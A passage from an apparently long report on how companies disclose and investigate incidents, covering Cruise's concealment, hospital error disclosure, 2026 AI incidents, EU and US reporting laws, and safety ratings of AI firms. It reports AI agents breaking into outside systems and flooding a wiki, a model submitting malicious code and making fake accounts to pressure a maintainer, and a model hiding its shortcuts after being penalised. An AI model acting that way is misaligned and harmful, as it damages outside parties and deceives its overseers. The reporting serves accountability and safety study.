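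The lawyers treated the engineer much as a blameless postmortem would. They concluded that Cruise's senior lawyers and government affairs staff should have made sure the regulators knew, whatever happened to his connection. The investigating lawyers were much harder on the leaders. When Cruise announced the findings, it said that its chief executive and two other senior executives had left since the crash, and that nine more people had left in December.

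Quinn Emanuel said the evidence did not establish that anyone meant to deceive the regulators. The best argument for that view is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours of the meeting, which would be odd if it were trying to hide something. But two employees described a colleague's relief that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging. The firm was also working for Cruise and GM, and did not interview the regulators.

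In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had given NHTSA a false record, intending to impede or influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Quinn Emanuel's investigation, which Cruise paid for, mostly examined the meetings, while the charge concerned the written report, so the findings don't strictly conflict. But someone who had read only Quinn Emanuel's findings would have formed a milder opinion of the company.

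Cruise's fines totaled about $2.1 million, much less than the $8 million it paid the injured woman, according to SFist (2024). The California Public Utilities Commission imposed its maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). NHTSA added $1.5 million and at least two years of closer supervision, and the prosecutors added $500,000.

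The California DMV suspended Cruise's permit on October 24, 2023, and Cruise then stopped driving nationwide and cut about a quarter of its workforce. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, though it cited the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the crash was probably only part of the reason.

Cruise might have lost its permit even if it had given a full account on October 3, because the DMV also judged its cars unsafe. But that account would have been defensible, since another driver caused the collision and fled. By not giving one, Cruise gave regulators reason to doubt everything else it told them.

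### Hospitals that admit errors

Lawyers often advise clients to say little after an accident because a plaintiff can use an admission against them. In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System instead began investigating cases in which a medical error might have harmed a patient, and explaining what it found. If the care had been unreasonable, the hospital also apologised and offered compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. It defended its staff, in court if necessary, when the care had been reasonable.

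Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) measured what happened to claims from 1995 to 2007 in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*:

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims a month per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Lawsuits a month per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years | −30% |

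The hospital's monthly liability costs also fell by more than half. At least, patients who would otherwise never have known about an error did not sue in large numbers.

The study can't show that candour caused the fall, because it had no comparison hospital and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the study's later years. The hospital also employed its own doctors and insured itself, so one organisation could decide to apologise and pay. Elsewhere, a doctor, a hospital and two insurers might each wait for another to accept responsibility.

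A later study, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), did use comparison hospitals. It followed four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some hospitals, other outcomes did not change significantly, and liability trends did not worsen at any. So admitting errors probably doesn't cost hospitals more, but the evidence that it saves them money is weaker than Michigan's figures suggest.

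An AI company's position differs from a hospital's. A hospital knows whom it hurt and can often give that person the explanation and money they want. After an AI incident, the company may also hear from state officials who want penalties and from rivals who want its secrets. Michigan's approach fits best where an agent has broken into a particular business, because the developer can tell that business quickly, help it repair the damage and offer to pay without waiting to see whether it sues.

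### How AI companies have reported their mistakes

How soon the public hears about an AI incident depends on how long the company takes to notice it and how long it then takes to publish. Companies prefer to be judged on the time they take to publish after noticing.

| Incident | Until the company knew | From then until it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: break-in at Hugging Face | A week after the attack ended | One day |
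| OpenAI: agents posting on a German wiki | Not publicly known | Several weeks, and only after outsiders found it |
| OpenAI: model in training reaching an outside chatbot | 18 minutes | About five days |
| Anthropic: three break-ins during cyber tests | About three months for the earliest | Six days |
| Anthropic: a fourth break-in | About seven months | A few weeks |

The wiki case is the worst of these. On September 4, 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a disused German site for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) recounts that unnamed employees had told Reuters they had known for weeks. If so,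 OpenAI probably knew about the wiki when it published, on August 26, its long report on the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI's explanation was that the industry lacked rules for sharing such incidents. It was "past time for us to define standards", the company wrote in a post that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reproduces. The explanation has some merit. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that even the European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, has reporting categories that do not clearly cover a wiki full of agents. But OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face break-in in July without such a standard, when the victim had already gone to the police, whereas the wiki's owner had hardly touched the site in a decade and was unlikely to complain.

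OpenAI has since begun a series of reports on misalignment. One covers the research model that reached an outside chatbot on September 20. OpenAI disclosed that the automatic stop failed and that confusion followed, though it could have presented the event only as a success for its monitoring. The details of what went wrong are more useful to other developers, who can test whether their own automatic stops work and whether their staff know what to do if one fails.

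Anthropic's disclosures show the strengths and weaknesses of publishing quickly. On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. On July 27 it notified its testing partner and two of the organisations, but it could not immediately reach the third. It published its findings on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions and might never have known about them without the search.

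Anthropic wrote that it was following "a blameless postmortem culture" and would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. The causes it listed included a misunderstanding with its partner about internet access, poor checking of connections before the tests and too little monitoring during them. It didn't say who had been responsible for checking the connections, or whether anyone had raised a doubt. Anthropic also contrasted its incidents with OpenAI's and described its own as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation.

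In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. After studying the models more closely, it concluded that they had been reckless and had dismissed strong evidence that their targets were real. It said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models had written about their own beliefs. In July it had also missed some records that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It could not identify a single root cause.

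Anthropic was right to publish in July, because other developers could start looking for the same problem. Its mistake was to explain the models' motives after a week's work, in a way that happened to make the company look better. An early report should cover what happened, who was affected and what the company has stopped doing, and give a date for publishing the rest. Anthropic also deserves credit for its correction, because few companies publish a second account less flattering than the first, and most readers would not have noticed if Anthropic had stayed silent.

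In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute and Anthropic each published an account that October. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that no harm had resulted, and Anthropic's assessment called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Both organisations had something to explain, since the institute had run the test with internet access and Anthropic had trained the model. With two accounts, readers can at least notice if one organisation leaves out something the other includes.

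Google disclosed a mistake that outsiders could hardly have discovered. During a training run, it accidentally used a model's written reasoning to penalise it for taking shortcuts. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google reported that the model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Any developer could make the same error and think its model had improved. Google risked fairly little by admitting the mistake, since nobody had suffered and the lesson supported its existing policy of not penalising written reasoning, and that is a good reason to expect many more such admissions.

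A company that publishes more about its incidents will look worse than one that keeps quiet. Of the 24 incidents from public sources in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 came from Anthropic's own descriptions of its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts partly reflect how much each company published, so they don't measure how often its models misbehaved.

### Who investigates

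When a company investigates itself, it chooses the questions. Outside investigators can ask different ones if the company gives them enough access and time. Companies have offered very different terms:

| | Cruise | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Quinn Emanuel | Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research | METR |
| Time | Three months | Six days on site | Eight weeks at first, with an option to extend |
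| Evidence | 88 interviews and more than 205,000 documents | More than 1,000 complete records of agents' work | Records from outside the incidents' dates, and staff who may share confidential information |

OpenAI had planned for the METR and Redwood team to spend two days on site but, to its credit, invited the team back twice when the first data proved inadequate. METR took no payment and praised the staff who found time to help. However, the investigation mostly covered July 7 to 13 and did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident. The team also could not run the research model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The team relied on OpenAI's own models to read so many records in so little time, and one of those models had taken part in the incident. In one case an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious.

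OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It also suggested changes to emphasis and tone, some of which the team accepted. To limit the effect of these changes, METR and OpenAI agreed to put a statement at the top of the report about whether OpenAI had removed anything important. The statement said it had not, except where the text noted otherwise. This is a clever compromise because it lets investigators warn readers of a gap without revealing the missing information, though it doesn't address questions the investigators weren't allowed to ask.

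Financial independence from a company therefore matters less than one might expect. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise, but Cruise let the firm's lawyers read executives' messages and ask who had known what and when. METR had no financial stake, but it could not examine why OpenAI's staff let the evaluations continue. Investigators need both financial independence and the freedom to examine what people inside the company knew and did. The NTSB had both when it investigated Uber's crash in Tempe, because its authority came from the law rather than the company's invitation.

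METR will also want access next time, so it might soften a criticism to keep the relationship, perhaps without noticing, and readers could not tell. A company could reduce that worry by agreeing in advance that certain events will lead to an outside investigation, that the investigators will set its scope, and that the company may remove only personal data, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. A third party could settle disagreements about what to remove.

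METR has asked companies to record incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. It wants those investigations to establish how far the misbehaviour went, which parts of training produced it and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, search the training data and interview staff. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that narrower investigations could give the public basic facts sooner.

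This would be a great improvement on six days. Its weakness is that METR's questions are mostly about the models' "motives" and training. A complete account of the Hugging Face break-in would also explain why word of the message board did not reach the people who restarted the evaluations, and why executives told two worried employees that testing had to go ahead. Researchers who study AI models may not be the best people to find that out, so a team could include someone who has investigated accidents in aviation or medicine.

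### Lawsuits after disclosure

Since the break-in, state attorneys general have demanded information from OpenAI, and Alabama has issued a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. On November 16, 2026, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

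An executive at another AI company could easily conclude that OpenAI should have published less. Its detailed timeline and its concession that some early signals could have led to an earlier response may both help California's lawyers. A postmortem is unusually useful to a plaintiff because it lists everything the company could have done differently.

OpenAI had little chance of keeping the break-in secret, because Hugging Face had already found the name of one of its servers. A lawsuit would also have let California demand internal records that OpenAI had never published. So OpenAI's candour probably didn't cause the suit, though it probably made the state's work faster and cheaper. But when nobody outside a company would ever discover an incident, as with Anthropic's break-ins, disclosing it may create a legal risk that would not otherwise exist.

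The law already offers some protection. California's Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from using a company's later repairs to prove negligence, so that companies don't leave hazards in place for fear of looking guilty. The rule protects repairs more clearly than the written findings behind them. In aviation, US law goes further and keeps the NTSB's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages, although the parties can use its investigators' factual reports. Legislators could treat AI postmortems similarly, by letting courts see what happened and when, but not the company's own analysis of what it should have done. However, victims would then have to pay experts to repeat that analysis.

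Prosecutors and regulators can also reward candour. The U.S. Attorney's Office deferred its prosecution of Cruise for three years partly because the company chose to publish Quinn Emanuel's findings. California's utilities commission, which fined Cruise the maximum, rejected calls for an independent investigation, so the one Cruise funded remained the fullest public account. Companies' lawyers currently have to guess how much a prompt and complete disclosure would reduce a penalty, and they tend to guess cautiously. Officials who want companies to admit mistakes could state the reduction beforehand.

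### Telling other companies in confidence

A company that is afraid to tell the public may still be willing to tell its competitors. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Companies can also disclose incidents anonymously, and METR's list of incidents includes two that companies shared with it this way.

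Confidential sharing lets a developer describe an unrepaired flaw without helping attackers, and do so within hours, before lawyers have agreed on the wording of a public statement. If OpenAI had privately described the message board it saw in late May, other developers could have looked for similar behaviour in their own tests two months earlier than Anthropic did. They might also have asked OpenAI what its agents were doing on the internet.

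Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify choices that designers of such systems have to make. These include who submits and receives reports, whether reporting is compulsory, whether near misses count, whether the reporter stays anonymous and what the recipient does next. Anonymity is hard when only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. If nobody has to act on a report, members may file it away and change nothing.

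The public gets little from a private arrangement. Hugging Face does not train frontier models and would probably not have received a warning sent only to leading developers, although its systems were the ones at risk. Journalists and legislators cannot ask about an incident they have never heard of. Members also share an interest in keeping embarrassing incidents within the group, and each could tell itself it had already reported them. OpenAI's admission in July reached everyone, including smaller developers and the businesses that agents might attack, and Anthropic found its own break-ins within three days.

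The best arrangement would combine the two. A company could tell other developers at once, tell anyone its agents had harmed as soon as it knew who they were, and publish a fuller account within a fixed period, say 60 days. An office outside the industry could hold the original reports, as NASA does for pilots, and publish the details if the company missed the deadline.

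## What do laws and company policies require, and how do companies score?

The European Union, China and several US states have passed rules on whether and when companies must report incidents. The EU also has a code on how companies should divide responsibility for severe risks among their leaders.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The most detailed duties are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding. The safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

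Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, citing "legal uncertainties", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Companies can comply with the Code by dividing responsibility for severe risks as follows, though they may choose another way. A board committee or similar body oversees how the company manages these risks. The executives who run research and products manage the risks from their own work and the response to serious incidents. At least one executive who runs neither research nor products supports and monitors them, and someone such as the head of internal audit assures the board that the system works. OpenAI put safety and research under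 one vice-president in July 2026, so it would need a different executive to do the monitoring if it wanted to comply this way.

Boards must also monitor whether these people get enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code requires resources to be "appropriate" to the risk but sets no minimum, so a company could give safety work 1% or 20% of its chips and defend either figure.

The Code gives examples of the signs of a healthy risk culture. Leaders explain the safety framework to staff, and staff can challenge decisions. Employees say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. People use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report. The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about severe risks that they reasonably believe to be true. Because these are only examples, a company could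 lack one and still argue that its culture is healthy.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are much more precise. A company has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A shorter deadline for a breach than for a death makes sense because an attack may still be spreading, and early notice can limit the damage.

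The initial report covers who was harmed, the chain of events and what the company has done. A root-cause analysis can come later. The company sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days. Anthropic explained its own break-ins too early, so this timetable would have suited it.

The root-cause analysis has to describe the model's outputs and what produced them, including any safeguards that failed. It doesn't have to explain why managers let a test continue, so a company could file a complete report on an incident like the Hugging Face break-in and leave out the human decisions that mattered most.

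Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Before that, it relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues with companies. The power to demand documents is of little use without enough staff to read them, and the Code's drafters warned in 2025 that the Commission's AI Office needed many more experts. They recommended 100 staff for its safety unit alone.

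### US states and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the internal governance that makes sure staff follow the framework. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

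The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights, and the second is death or injury after the developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

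SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. The company may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what the company is doing about their report. An engineer in another job who notices something strange may not qualify. The clause also doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

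New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, uses similar definitions but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois' SB 315 has whistleblower clauses like California's and adds independent audits. In Congress, three proposals would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models, but none had become law by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

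China revised its national emergency plan in February 2025 to list AI safety alongside dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks. The plan mainly covers how officials should prepare. Companies' duties come from other rules, which were written with illegal content in mind. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI (2023), a company must remove unlawful material, retrain the model if necessary and report the matter to the authorities. The Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses the risks of the most advanced models.

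| Law | What leaders have to report | Deadline | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the Code | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
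| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| China's Interim Measures | Unlawful content and misuse by users | No fixed number of days | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover under related laws | August 2023 |

The EU's maximum fines are much larger than those in California and New York. For a company with annual worldwide revenue of €30 billion, the EU's maximum is €900 million. A $1 million fine is less than 20 minutes of that company's revenue, so bad publicity is probably the stronger threat in California and New York.

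### The same deadlines applied to July 2026

On July 20, OpenAI's responders connected the company's agents with the attack on Hugging Face. Counting from that day, the deadline would have been July 23 in New York, July 25 in the EU and August 4 in California. OpenAI told the public on July 21, so it could easily have met all three. But the attack had begun nine days before OpenAI made the connection, and a company can meet every deadline in the table even if it takes weeks to notice an incident.

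None of these laws clearly required a report. New York's was not in force, and the EU could not yet impose fines. Lawyers could also dispute whether the Code covers a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The break-in injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so California would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that made catastrophe more likely.

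The reporting rules are even weaker for near misses. The Code mentions them only as supporting data in a report on a serious incident, and California's definitions mostly require that someone has already been hurt. Probably none of these laws would have required OpenAI to report what its staff saw in May or on June 27.

New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the company concludes that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. A manager therefore can't extend it by declining to reach a conclusion. California's period starts when the company "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about whose knowledge counts in a case like the German wiki.

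### What an inspector can check

Some of these duties leave dates and documents behind. Others depend on how people behave when no inspector is present.

| Duty | What an inspector could examine | What the inspector could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Report on time | The date of the report and of the first alert | Staff who saw something earlier and told nobody |
| Provide an anonymous channel | A test report, and the monthly updates that follow | Employees who don't trust the channel |
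| Appoint a risk executive outside research and products | The organisation chart | A chief executive who ignores that person |
| Provide adequate resources | Budgets, rosters and chip hours | Whether the amount is enough |
| Set the right tone from the top | Speeches, memos and staff surveys | What leaders do when a launch is at stake |

Companies will spend most effort on the duties in the upper rows, because failing them is easy to prove. That effort is still useful, because employees can't report anonymously unless the company has set up a channel for it, and a fixed deadline gives cautious lawyers a reason to stop editing a report and send it.

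Surveys are the best attempt to measure tone. In its notes on best practice, the Institute suggests that at least 70% of staff should agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". But a company with 1,000 employees, 50 of whom work on safety, could reach 70% even if all 50 disagreed. An inspector would need the results for each team, with some protection for anonymity in small teams.

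### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and her co-authors wrote their paper at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They compared the published safety frameworks of 12 companies with 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. For each criterion, a company received between 0% (no mention) and 100% (an exemplary commitment). A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher initially scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, and two more checked the scores for consistency. The team then averaged the scores, weighting each criterion by importance.

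Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the companies are measured against a standard that older industries took decades to reach.

The team also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best commitment any rival had made on each criterion. For example, if one company scored 90% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scored 0% and 60%, their averages would be 45% and 30%, but a company that matched the higher score on each criterion would average 75%. Across the real criteria, this "peer ceiling" is 54%, three times the median. For governance, the part that depends most on leaders, it is 75%, against a median of 20%. Other companies have already written down most of what is missing on governance, so immature science doesn't excuse the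 low scores.

| What the framework should contain | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed with a model | Anthropic, OpenAI and four others 75% | xAI and Cohere 10% |
| Procedures for escalation | NVIDIA 75% | Google DeepMind, Meta and three others 10% or lower |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic 75% | Eight companies 0% |
| A board committee for risk | OpenAI and Naver 90% | Nine companies 10% or lower |
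| Tone from the top | Anthropic, Amazon, G42 and xAI 50% | Google DeepMind and Meta 10% |
| Risk culture in daily work | NVIDIA 75%, Anthropic and xAI 50% | Eight companies 10% or lower |
| Freedom to speak up | Anthropic and G42 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75% | OpenAI 25% |

The culture scores measure what companies have written, so it is easy to read too much into them. NVIDIA leads on risk culture because its framework describes building awareness of risk into engineers' daily work, interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs and holding regular safety drills. Stelling and colleagues did not check whether any of this happens. They acknowledge that companies can break such promises, and give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results its framework had promised. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came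 third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score so that readers can check for favouritism.

The method is better at showing when a company has changed its wording. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 named three internal councils that made decisions about dangerous capabilities. The next version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". The same people may still make the decisions, but an employee with an urgent concern can no longer tell from the framework which body will decide.

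Anthropic's score is out of date because SaferAI assessed the company's May 2025 policy. The February 2026 version dropped Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index covers more than companies' frameworks. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies from published policies, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered, and organized it under 37 headings. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and were free to decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The overall score is an average on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

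| Company | Overall score | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Quality of whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | B+ | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B- | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | B- | 5.6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | 0.5 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | 0.0 |
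| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- | 0.5 |

The index has no separate grade for incident response. The experts considered reports of serious incidents as one of ten items under information sharing. Another item is whether a company publishes its models' standing instructions. Two of the ten depend on the Institute's own activities: whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. The evidence is therefore more informative about incidents than the grade.

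The whistleblowing scores are based on 29 detailed questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do fairly well on the beginning of the process, such as who may report and through which channels, but badly on what happens afterwards. None of the nine companies promises to watch for retaliation for a year after an investigation closes, and none tracks measures such as how often people who report are satisfied or suffer retaliation. Only OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within seven days.

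A good policy also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Meta's policy earned 4.7, but the company obtained an emergency arbitration ruling barring Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir criticizing the company. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta employees with safety concerns have probably heard more about that case than about the policy.

The index uses evidence up to June 3, 2026, so its grades do not reflect the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's own break-ins or the dismissals at OpenAI. The two companies with the highest scores later disclosed some of the year's most serious incidents. The ranking could still be right, since both run unusually capable models and publish more about their failures than most. But neither the index nor SaferAI has shown that companies with higher scores have fewer incidents or handle them better.

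### When silence counts as absence

Both ratings rely largely on what companies publish or choose to tell the raters. If a company says nothing about a practice, it usually gets zero, whether it lacks the practice or keeps it private. OpenAI, for example, had an incident response plan before July 2026, but someone reading only its framework could have concluded that it had none.

Raters can reach very different scores when they read different documents. SaferAI gave OpenAI 25% for freedom to speak up because its framework includes no promise to protect employees from retaliation. The Institute gave OpenAI full marks on that point because a separate OpenAI policy does include one. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for the promise of whistleblower protection in its framework, but the Institute scored xAI's policy 1 out of 10 because it found so little detail behind the promise.

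Answering a survey can also raise a score. Google DeepMind has not published its whistleblowing policy, but it described the policy to the Institute and scored nearly as well as Anthropic, whose policy is public. Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions and received zero. The Institute says it can't verify companies' answers and that its method may undervalue safety culture. A high score is therefore weak evidence of what a company's staff would do during an incident. A low score is still a good reason to ask the company for documents.

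### Do safety frameworks neglect response?

Safety frameworks devote much more space to preventing a dangerous model from causing harm than to responding if one does. In SaferAI's ratings, ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for their rules on whether to develop or release a model, but five scored 10% or lower on escalation. In the Institute's survey, OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. The answer is surprising because OpenAI had signed the EU's Code and was already subject to California's law, but the company may have meant only that it had no policy beyond its legal duties.

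Raters of AI companies tend to give incident response little weight. SaferAI, for example, scores companies on risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Incident response appears mainly as part of one governance criterion, so a company could greatly improve its response and hardly change its score.

A company can put prevention first and keep its detailed response plan private while still publishing who takes charge of an incident, how quickly that person must decide and when staff last practised. Putting prevention first makes sense because nobody can recall model weights once a thief has copied them, and no response plan can bring back people who die in an epidemic. A public framework is a poor place for the detailed plan because an attacker could learn from it which systems the company shuts down first.

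Companies have begun to fill the gap, partly because of new legal pressure. METR's (2025) framework template, which is based on the EU's Code, has a heading for "Serious incident response readiness". Anthropic's compliance framework of February 2026 describes how staff identify a possible incident and notify an AI Incident Commander, who is joined by a team of specialists. It also describes how the company reports to the authorities within the legal deadlines. Meta's revised framework commits the company to updating a model's published report if that model is involved in a major incident. The Institute's reviewers credited Z.ai with some meaningful preparation for incidents even though it has no published framework. OpenAI announced its new protocol in August, after the index had closed.

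The criticism was therefore fairer in 2024 than it is now, at least for the largest companies. Their additions since then mostly cover who takes charge of an incident and whom the company tells. None of the index's entries on incident reporting gives a response time or the result of a drill. Anthropic's plan was already in place when its models broke into outside companies in the spring of 2026, but an incident commander couldn't take charge until someone noticed the break-ins.

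## Can leaders build a safety culture, or do incentives decide?

A government can fine an AI company for filing a report late, but it can't order staff to notice trouble early or executives to listen to them. Since the 1980s, researchers have argued about whether leaders can create these habits and whether the habits are enough to prevent a disaster. Most of the evidence comes from warships, nuclear reactors and bombers.

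### Aircraft carriers

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. Their examples included air traffic control centres, a nuclear power station and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, whose crews launch and land jets on a short, moving runway crowded with fuel and weapons. Their paper *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) reports that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck may stop flight operations without asking anyone, and must do so if he sees danger. Officers may criticise his judgement afterwards, but they don't punish him for being wrong.

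Who makes decisions on a carrier also depends on the pace of work. In quiet periods, orders come down through the ranks. When the pace rises, the person who knows most about a problem decides what to do, whatever their rank. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call this "deference to expertise" in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). They also describe a "preoccupation with failure", the habit of treating small oddities as signs of a larger fault. In one example, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent the aircraft in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony.

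Many aircraft carrier crew members are barely 20, and a large share leave every year. Much of the carriers' reliability must therefore come from the Navy's training and leadership rather than from unusually careful or experienced people. This is the best reason to think that an AI company's leaders could make their company reliable in the same way.

But the Berkeley researchers chose organisations that were already succeeding, so they couldn't show how many others had the same habits and failed. Carrier crews also repeat the same task thousands of times with machines they understand, and the Navy doesn't risk losing customers to a competitor while a crew looks for a tool.

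### Accidents that careful people can't prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems would fail however well people ran them. He developed this view, known as normal accident theory, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light in the control room made it look as though the valve had closed, because the light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

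In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argues that nobody could have foreseen how the faults, each fairly small, would combine, or understood the combination in time. He calls a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned, and tightly coupled if one failure leads to the next too fast for people to step in. In his view, a system that is both will sooner or later have an accident that its operators can't prevent. He calls such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare.

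Perrow argued that culture can't easily prevent accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because the two properties require opposite kinds of management. Staff need freedom to improvise when a system is complex, but they need to carry out rehearsed orders immediately when it is tightly coupled. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

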